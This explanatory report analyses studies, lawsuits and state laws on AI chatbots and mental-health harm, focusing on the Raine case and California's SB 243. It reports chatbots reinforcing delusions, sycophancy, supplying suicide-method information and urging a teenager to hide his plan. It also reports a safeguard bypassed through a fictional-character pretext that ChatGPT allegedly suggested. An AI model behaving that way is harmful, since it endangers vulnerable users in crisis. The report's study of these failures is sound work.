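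In June 2025, a Stanford-led team published tests of chatbots as therapists. In one experiment, models read short descriptions of people with different conditions and answered questions such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person. The models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. In another experiment, the team gave models messages that expressed delusions, suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, mania or obsessions. Human therapists replied appropriately about 93% of the time, and commercial therapy chatbots about half the time. Moore and colleagues recall in their later study of chat logs that some replies encouraged delusional thinking.

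ChatGPT still handled delusions poorly in 2026. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, in Psychiatric News, reports a test in which ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to messages typical of psychosis. According to JAMA Network, all three versions tested had high failure rates, but GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use.

### Simulated conversations with people in crisis

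Longer simulations come closer to real use. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios, in which a simulated user moved through the stages of a psychiatric crisis. They tested GPT-5 and three freely available models. A language model classified 53% of replies as making further harm less likely, 37% as making it more likely and 10% as making no difference. It did this without the earlier conversation, so it could have misclassified some replies.

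*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, is the broadest comparison of products. The team, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested six products through their public interfaces between May and July 2026. They had a language model play six suicidal people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, first with suicidal thoughts and then with a plan. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5.4 flagged harmful chatbot behaviour, such as validating hopelessness, glorifying suicide or offering the chatbot in place of professional care.

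| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps did worse when the simulated user had a plan. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful flags per conversation to 18, and the "Best Friend" character's from about 11 to 21. GPT-5.5 improved, from 3.0 flags to 1.3. Claude Sonnet 5, the safest product, still received at least one harmful flag in 46.7% of conversations.

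Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them. The companion apps often responded without judgement but rarely referred users to help. A crisis protocol that only detects suicidal talk would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

The results support a distinction between companion apps and general-purpose chatbots, though JCOTS considered that distinction meaningless for policy. Grok is a clear exception, and a law that covered only products marketed as companions would not apply to it.

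The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but GPT-5.4 flagged the replies, and it may favour those from its successor, GPT-5.5. One reply could receive several flags. The simulated users wrote partly in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English, which some products may handle badly. The team deliberately chose the "Bully Cheerleader" as a hostile character. Still, the gap between 10% and more than 75% is probably too large for these problems to explain.

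### Whether newer models do better

OpenAI's own tests show large improvements. In October 2025, its clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm, 39% fewer about psychosis and mania, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

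The updated GPT-5 scored 92% on psychosis and mania in an automated test, up from 27% for the version OpenAI released in August. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Even so, a score of 27% for a model already in public use shows that the company's earlier release checks had left much unmeasured.

In *DelusionEval*, the independent replay of real conversations, Moore and colleagues also found progress, but it was not steady. GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time, the later GPT-4o about 50%, and GPT-5.4 only 15.6%. Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond with the user 27.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra reasoning before each reply made little difference.

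These percentages come from conversations that the team picked because they had gone wrong, and another OpenAI model judged the replies. The test may understate the problem. When the team reran GPT-4o on these conversations, it behaved much better than the chatbots had in the originals. Part of that gap is expected, because the team had selected the worst passages. But the rerun also left out the memory and standing instructions that an app adds to a conversation, so a model that passes such a test may still fail in a real product.

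## From August 2025: lawsuits over ChatGPT and Gemini

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. By July 2026 OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over suicide and other self-harm, and plaintiffs' lawyers told a San Francisco judge to expect 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Google also faces suits over Gemini. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* appeared on 1 December 2026, it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

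### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines filed Adam's chat logs with their complaint. By their account, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and told it about suicidal thoughts that November. At first it encouraged him to think positively, but from January 2025 it allegedly gave him information about methods. He survived more than one attempt that spring. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find signs of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to hide them. It allegedly helped him draft a suicide note too. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released its unusually sycophantic update, so his case concerns an earlier version of GPT-4o.

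The parents brought claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring software had repeatedly flagged Adam's messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing. They also alleged that before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended such conversations, and that it had told the model to assume users meant well.

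In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and had found information about suicide on a website and from at least one other AI service. It also said that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". According to OpenAI, he got around its safeguards by pretending to be building a character, and broke its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

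These accounts are mostly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between. Moore and colleagues found this pattern in other users' logs.

### The growth in lawsuits

On 6 November 2025, the two organisations that had represented Megan Garcia against Character.AI filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman in California. Four concerned users who had died by suicide, including 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey and 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin brought the other three, suing for psychological harm to themselves. In a statement reported in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the lawyers alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

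Their claims include assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, but these are civil suits for money and court orders, so nobody faces prison. The lawyers rely on California's criminal code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide.

Joel Gavalas filed the first wrongful-death suit over Gemini on 4 March 2026. He alleged that Gemini drew his 36-year-old son, Jonathan, into a series of delusions, sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport, and then coached him to kill himself (O'Brien, 2026). Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports.

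A second Gemini suit, reported in November 2026, concerns a 13-year-old in North Carolina. She had discussed suicidal thoughts and methods for months on a school Chromebook, often through AI Mode in Google Search. Her parents allege that Google put Gemini into school products without fair warning to parents or administrators (Love (2026), in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*). Unlike in the other cases, neither the girl nor her parents chose the product.

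*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced five new private suits in two days in mid-October 2026, alongside eight by state attorneys general. One is a proposed class action over children's data. Another concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His family's lawyers allege that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Two more plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT made them psychotic, and say they are recovering.

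Some newer claims have little to do with companionship. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

### Coordination in San Francisco and the rulings so far

California allows one judge to handle similar civil cases from different counties. Each family keeps its own case, but the lawyers share evidence about the company, and the judge can decide common legal questions once for all the cases.

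On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination of twelve suits as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. The Raines had sued more than two months before the next families, so they had the most to lose from delay. Murphy suspended all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over and barred "further proceedings on pleading challenges" in the meantime. Pleading challenges are California's equivalent of the motion to dismiss that Judge Anne Conway mostly denied in *Garcia*.

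The group later grew to 19 suits, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. At a hearing on 24 July 2026, the judge was still planning how the litigation would proceed. Swift reported that it could last for years.

Judges have settled some other procedural and interim points:

- In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, let a suit over the same killing go ahead alongside the state case. OpenAI had argued that the two were too similar. Seeborg found "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter", according to Courthouse News.
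- That month a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked and to give his chat logs to the lawyers of the woman who feared him (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

None of these orders decides whether OpenAI owed a user a duty, whether ChatGPT is defective or caused a death, or whether it is a product, as Conway held in part for Character.AI. The families allege all of these points and OpenAI denies them. The precedents available to the judges involve churches, radio stations and machinery.

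### Whether a provider owes adults a duty of care

Gavalas and Shamblin were adults, so their families cannot rely on the special protection the law gives children. They are helped by the general rule in California's Civil Code that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. But courts distinguish between adding to a danger and failing to rescue someone from it, so a passer-by on a beach, for example, has no general duty to save a drowning swimmer.

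OpenAI's most useful precedent on this point is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). After a suicidal 24-year-old killed himself, his parents argued that the pastors who had counselled him should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to prevent his suicide. It limited that duty to relationships such as a hospital's with its patient, and worried that a wider duty would discourage people from offering counsel. OpenAI can argue that a general-purpose chatbot resembles a hospital even less than a pastor does. It can also argue that adults have a right to discuss death in private, without a company interrupting or reporting them.

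The families can reply that they are suing over what ChatGPT did, not only over a failure to rescue. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a traveling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had created the danger.

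A California appeals court reached the opposite result in 1988, when it rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The court distinguished *Weirum* partly because a musician on a recording is not urging a particular listener to act in real time. A chatbot replies to one person in real time, so it is closer to the radio contest.

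The families' argument is therefore stronger where the logs contain encouragement from ChatGPT than where it only missed a warning sign. A user's age affects what a duty requires more than whether the duty exists. A provider might reasonably alert a 15-year-old's parents, but few adults would accept the provider contacting their parents. Product liability claims do not depend on age, since the maker of a faulty heater is liable to adults as well as children.

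Foreseeability also depends on when evidence of the risk became available. OpenAI published its estimate of the number of suicidal ChatGPT users in October 2025, months after Adam died. His parents will need earlier evidence, such as the alleged flags on his messages.

### What a safer design would have been

California is one of the states that use both tests for a design defect, consumer expectations and safer design. Under a 1978 precedent, *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a plaintiff who chooses the safer-design test only has to show that the design caused the injury. The maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost.

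The Raines say ChatGPT should have stopped the dangerous conversations, directed Adam to help and sent his messages to a human reviewer. They allege that OpenAI already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. In their petition for coordination, the lawyers in the other cases blame a wider set of features: ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, human mannerisms, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour.

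OpenAI can answer that suicidal messages are harder to recognise than requests for song lyrics. "I can't do this any more" may come from a person in danger or from a student frustrated with a maths assignment. Ending the conversation could also leave a suicidal person alone, and some early Replika users credited the chatbot with keeping them alive.

Human review would be expensive but possible. By OpenAI's figures, roughly 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff. A provider could reduce that number by reviewing only repeated or severe flags, which, according to Adam's parents, would have included his messages.

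The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives more support to the proposal to reduce a chatbot's warmth than to the proposal to limit its memory. The long conversations that Moore and colleagues replayed support the proposed change of ending or resetting a conversation after repeated danger signs.

The Raines allege that OpenAI removed an earlier safeguard, and this is their most valuable allegation for showing that a safer design was feasible. If they prove it, OpenAI can hardly argue that such a design was impossible, though it could still argue that the safeguard cut off people whom ChatGPT might have helped.

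OpenAI's later models are also relevant because an updated GPT-5 gave far fewer bad replies about suicide in the company's own tests. California normally keeps evidence of later repairs out of negligence cases, so that companies are not punished for making improvements. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases. Jurors might therefore be able to consider GPT-5 when deciding the Raines' strict liability claims but not their negligence claims.

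### Misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI argues that Adam misused ChatGPT. Its terms forbade use for self-harm and required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and he disguised his purpose by saying he was working on a fictional character. The company can argue that a person who lies to get past a safeguard is responsible for what follows.

Misuse is a complete defence to a California product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company can easily foresee that a teenager might pretend his questions are for a story. The ban suggests that OpenAI knew people would use ChatGPT while suicidal. The New York Times reported that ChatGPT had given Adam the idea for the pretence by telling him that it could provide information about suicide for writing or "world-building".

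The terms are also a weak contract defence. California lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and a manufacturer cannot use contract terms to escape strict liability for personal injury to minors or adults.

Misuse could still reduce the damages. California law divides responsibility by percentage, even in product liability cases. If jurors valued a family's loss at $10 million and found the user 30% at fault, the family would receive $7 million. An adult who deliberately bypassed a safeguard would probably bear a larger share than a 16-year-old who did the same.

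### Whether suicide breaks the chain of causation

California jurors decide whether the defendant's wrong was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The wrong must have contributed in more than a remote or trivial way, but it need not be the only cause. It generally does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. The Raine case illustrates this test because both sides have set out their facts.

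Causation depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened if ChatGPT had worked properly. The Raines have to identify a particular fault, but they do not have to show that Adam would have lived if chatbots did not exist. Whether he would have lived without the fault depends on which fault they choose.

OpenAI alleges that Adam also got detailed information about suicide methods from a website and another AI service. If that is right, he might well have had the same knowledge even if ChatGPT had refused to provide any, so the fact that ChatGPT provided it is a weak basis for causation.

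*Advice to hide his plan.* If ChatGPT had told Adam to let his family see the signs, as he wanted, his parents could have found them and got him treatment. OpenAI's point about other sources carries less weight here because no website would have answered that particular message. The company's better reply is that Adam had already reached out to people who did not respond. His parents can answer that a hint someone misses is different from evidence left in plain sight.

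*Failure to stop the conversations.* If ChatGPT had ended the conversations, Adam could have opened another app. A call from a reviewer to his parents would probably have changed events more, so the claim is stronger if the safer design includes an alert.

The parents have to show that one of these changes would more likely than not have prevented his death. They would meet that standard if an expert persuaded jurors that an alert would have saved 60 of 100 teenagers in Adam's position, but not if the number were 40. No study of chatbots provides such a number, so experts would have to infer it from research on suicide prevention and from the logs.

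OpenAI can then argue that suicide is a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 decision by a California appeals court, supports this argument in negligence cases. It held that a negligent defendant is not liable if the person understood what he was doing and could have controlled it, but may be liable if the negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse. Weeks of planning could therefore count against the Raines, even though the same planning made the danger visible in the logs.

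The families can argue that an act does not break the chain of causation when the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unwatched cannot escape liability by pointing to the suicide. OpenAI would reply that it never had custody of Adam, as a hospital has of its patient. *Tate* also predates California's adoption of strict product liability in 1963, so the San Francisco judge may have to decide how far the *Tate* rule applies to a defective product.

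A claim for intentional harm would avoid the "uncontrollable impulse" rule. Under *Tate*, a defendant who intends to cause serious mental distress can be liable if the distress is a substantial factor in the suicide. The assisted-suicide claims face a similar requirement, because the criminal code covers only someone who "deliberately" encourages the act. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. The case shows that words alone can count as a cause of suicide. But Carter knew whom she was talking to and what she wanted him to do. The families would have to show that someone at OpenAI had a comparable intention, and the chatbot's words do not show that.

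OpenAI would have less evidence for an alternative explanation in the case of Mathias Habib. His lawyers say that he had no psychiatric history and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This shows that the conversations covered these ideas, but does not establish that they changed what he believed.

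Jurors may be more receptive to such claims than older precedents suggest. In *KGM v. Meta*, a suit over social media addiction, a jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube. Rachel Lanier, who co-led the trial team in that case, is one of the lead lawyers in the San Francisco cases.

### Whether Section 230 covers text the model writes

Section 230 protects a service from liability only for information that someone else provided, not for anything the service helped create, even "in part". The dispute is therefore over who creates a chatbot's text.

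Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the industry group Chamber of Progress, argues that chatbots should qualify for Section 230 protection because their output depends on the user's instructions, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. The model was also trained on other people's writing. A federal appeals court has protected Google from liability for the short extracts its software assembles from web pages, and Miers's side can present chatbot text as a more elaborate version of these. A practical argument is that if every harmful reply could lead to years of litigation, providers might refuse to discuss suicide at all, even with people who need help.

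Eugene Volokh, a law professor, rejects the point about training data. According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, he argues that people also make sentences by rearranging words they have come across, and they are still liable for what they write. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, said in 2023 that it does not protect text composed by a chatbot. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing that year, but his remark was not a ruling.

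Trial courts have ruled on related questions. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform did not lose its Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate users' posts. The same court was less protective in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), where AI tools had allegedly helped produce advertisements, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. The *Bouck* plaintiffs won on Section 230 but later lost on securities law (Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026). In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over statements by Bard, Gemini's predecessor. The judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents, and Claims Journal (2026) reported no ruling on Section 230.

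These cases suggest that protection depends on who composed the text. A provider has a fair claim to protection when its chatbot reproduces a paragraph from someone's website, but no third party wrote the sentence when the chatbot tells a particular teenager to hide his plans from his family. The user's prompt affects what the model writes, but so do OpenAI's training and instructions, and a company responsible "in part" for the content loses protection. The families therefore have the better reading of the statute, though *Bouck* and *Forrest* concerned advertisements and do not bind the judge in San Francisco.

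Some design claims might survive even if Section 230 covered the chatbot's text. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The court reasoned that the parents blamed Snap as a product designer, not as the publisher of anyone's post. The same reasoning could apply to a claim that ChatGPT lacked an alert system.

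In August 2026 the same appeals court held that Meta could not immediately appeal rulings that denied it Section 230 protection (Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). This makes the defence less useful to companies in federal court, because a provider that loses on it early will usually have to hand over evidence, and may have to face trial, before it can appeal. The coordinated cases are in state court, where OpenAI could ask a higher court to step in sooner, but that court could decline.

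### People harmed by a user

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and ChatGPT had repeatedly told him such fears were justified. In December her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). Soelberg's own estate brought the separate federal suit that Seeborg allowed to continue. The two suits raise different causal questions, because a finding that ChatGPT helped cause the killing would not settle whether it also caused the suicide.

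Other victims say that OpenAI should have warned someone. In California, this argument starts from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Later California law limits the duty to serious threats against people who can reasonably be identified. In 1991, a Florida appeals court refused to adopt such a duty.

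That difference matters for the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed Tiru Chabba and one other person. Chabba's widow is suing OpenAI. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about weapons and about when and where he would find the most people (PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Her claims include negligent entrustment, the theory used against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver (Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*). OpenAI has denied wrongdoing. It asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

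OpenAI would find it harder to plead ignorance over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims and their families filed seven suits in San Francisco alleging that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public (2026)). However, *Tarasoff* involved a threat to a named person, which is different from a general danger to a community.

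Victims can argue that a provider with evidence of a planned attack can prevent it with little effort by calling the police. OpenAI can reply that it is not a therapist, that most violent talk never leads to violence, and that a duty to report would expose many harmless users to police visits. A duty based only on what a provider actually knows could also encourage companies to monitor less to reduce their liability. Courts could avoid this by asking what a reasonably careful provider would have detected, but they would then have to decide how closely providers should watch private conversations.

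The Adams estate has less need to establish a duty to warn. It mainly alleges that ChatGPT strengthened the delusion that led to the killing, so it can argue, as in *Weirum*, that OpenAI itself created the danger.

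## 2025: the first state statutes, on companions in New York and California and on AI therapy elsewhere

The lawsuits had not settled what providers owe their users when state legislatures began to write specific duties into law. In 2025 New York and California passed the first American statutes on companion chatbots, and Utah, Nevada and Illinois passed laws on AI therapy. A statute can require a safeguard before anyone gets hurt. It can also establish a duty, so that an injured person doesn't have to argue that one exists, though they usually still have to prove causation.

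### New York's companion law

New York's legislature passed its companion law as part of the 2025 budget, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The law took effect on 5 November 2025.

New York Legislature's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines AI companions as AI systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, whether romantic or platonic. To qualify, a system must use what it remembers of earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes customer-service bots, internal business tools and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

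Replika fits this definition easily, but ChatGPT is a harder case. It can remember a user and discuss his divorce for months, but OpenAI could argue that it seldom raises emotional subjects unprompted and that the company markets it as a tool. The law may not protect a person who confides in ChatGPT every night, depending on how a court reads "designed".

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service such as 988. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a clear notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear when an interaction begins, though this opening notice is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

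Melanie DeFiore, in *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, describes the law as protecting people who seek emotional support from chatbots, particularly the young. But the law has no special rules for minors and doesn't limit sexual content or engagement features. One advantage is that operators can comply without knowing users' ages. In 2026, a bill to prohibit companion features considered unsafe for minors reached its third reading in the New York State Senate.

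Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by asking a court to stop the violation and impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. An operator that ran for 30 days without a protocol would risk a penalty of up to $450,000, which could ruin a start-up but would barely affect a large provider. The law contains no private right of action, so an injured user still has to rely on negligence, product liability or consumer-protection law.

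### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243, authored by state senator Steve Padilla, on 13 October 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

In California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, whatever its designer intended. A companion chatbot gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The statute excludes:

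- bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- video-game characters that discuss only the game and cannot talk about mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response

ChatGPT probably meets this definition. The first exclusion doesn't apply because people don't use ChatGPT only for productivity. The definition's breadth also worries businesses that don't intend to offer companionship. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the example of a hotel's virtual concierge that guests like enough to keep talking to. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* (2026) also warns that the line between a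 companion and a purely functional chatbot may not always be clear.

**Disclosure.** Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. They must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

**Crisis protocol.** An operator may not let a chatbot talk with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. Giving a hotline number is not enough, because a chatbot can do so and still send dangerous replies, as ChatGPT allegedly did in the Raine case. But the statute requires operators to maintain a protocol without setting a standard for how often it must work, so one dangerous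 reply would not by itself prove a violation.

**Known minors.** An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell the user that they are talking with AI. At least every three hours of a continuing conversation, it must by default remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. This last duty is narrow, since a sexual role-play in text, like those Megan Garcia described in her complaint, might involve neither. The knowledge requirement also weakens these duties, because an operator that never asks users their age can more easily say it did not know.

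**Annual reports.** From 1 July 2027, operators must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for responding to suicidal ideation and for preventing harmful replies about it. The office will publish the data, which must not identify users. The statute requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but does not list any. The counts will be hard to interpret because one person may receive many referrals. A high total could also mean either that many users are in crisis or that the operator is good at detecting crises. Operators do not have to report their number of users, so the reports alone will not show the rate of referrals per user.

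Children's advocates thought the bill was too weak. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said that after pressure from the industry it offered "minimal protections" and was "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

### What a claimant could recover under SB 243

SB 243's private right of action is its biggest difference from New York's law. Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 "per violation". The statute does not define a violation.

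Suppose an operator knows that a user is 15 but never sends her the reminders. On 100 days she chats for seven hours without stopping, so the operator misses two reminders a day, at three hours and at six. Suppose she also proves that the missed reminders caused $40,000 of actual damage, including the cost of treatment.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Amount at $1,000 each | What she recovers, before fees |
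|---|---|---|---|
| The whole failure to send reminders | 1 | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Each day without reminders | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Each missed reminder | 200 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The choice matters even more in a class action. If 50,000 users had the same history but only trivial losses, the operator would owe $50 million on the first reading and $10 billion on the last.

Earlier cases differ on how to count violations. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), which concerned civil penalties for misleading sales pitches, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer deceived, however many false statements the customer had heard. Operators would cite that approach. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the fast-food chain White Castle could face a separate claim each time it scanned an employee's fingerprint without proper consent. The company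 estimated its potential liability at more than $17 billion, and Illinois lawmakers limited such awards the following year.

The girl in the example would also have to show that the missing reminders caused her injury, which is difficult unless a reminder would have changed what she did. A family could more plausibly link a death to a missing crisis protocol. The $1,000 minimum helps people who can prove a real but small injury, and the award of legal fees makes it easier for them to find a lawyer.

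Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* predicted that SB 243's private right of action would bring intense scrutiny. Claims under SB 243 add to those under other laws, so a family can also sue for negligence and product liability. Another law in the same package bars companies that develop, alter or use AI from avoiding liability by arguing that it acted autonomously, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The Raines probably cannot use SB 243, because Adam died almost nine months before it took effect.

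### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that Common Sense Media sponsored. It would have banned operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists six kinds:

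- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety
- putting engagement ahead of the other safeguards

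In a negligence case, a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Under AB 1064, foreseeability would have decided whether the company could offer the product to children. Suppose tests showed that a chatbot encouraged disordered eating in one conversation out of 100,000. The company could foresee that this would happen again, so on a literal reading it could not have offered the chatbot to children, however much it had spent on prevention.

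Newsom wrote that the restrictions were so broad they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. His concern was reasonable, since even the safest product Liao and colleagues tested sometimes gave harmful replies. Their categories of harm differ from the bill's, but few if any providers could currently guarantee that their chatbots would never behave in such ways.

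CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, had made a similar case when it asked for the veto on behalf of a coalition, citing vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards". The coalition argued that ordinary weight-loss tips could count as encouragement if the user had an eating disorder the chatbot had no information about. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics also objected that the rule on validation would make companies and regulators judge what is factual.

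Supporters regarded the bill as narrow because the list was closed and legislators had already cut other provisions. Its definition of a companion chatbot also followed New York's, with three required features, although according to the analysis it could include ChatGPT. A judge might have read "foreseeably" to exclude rare failures or replies a user had obtained by trickery. Society does keep some products from children until their makers show they are safe. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the sponsor blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* likewise described the governor as largely siding with technology groups.

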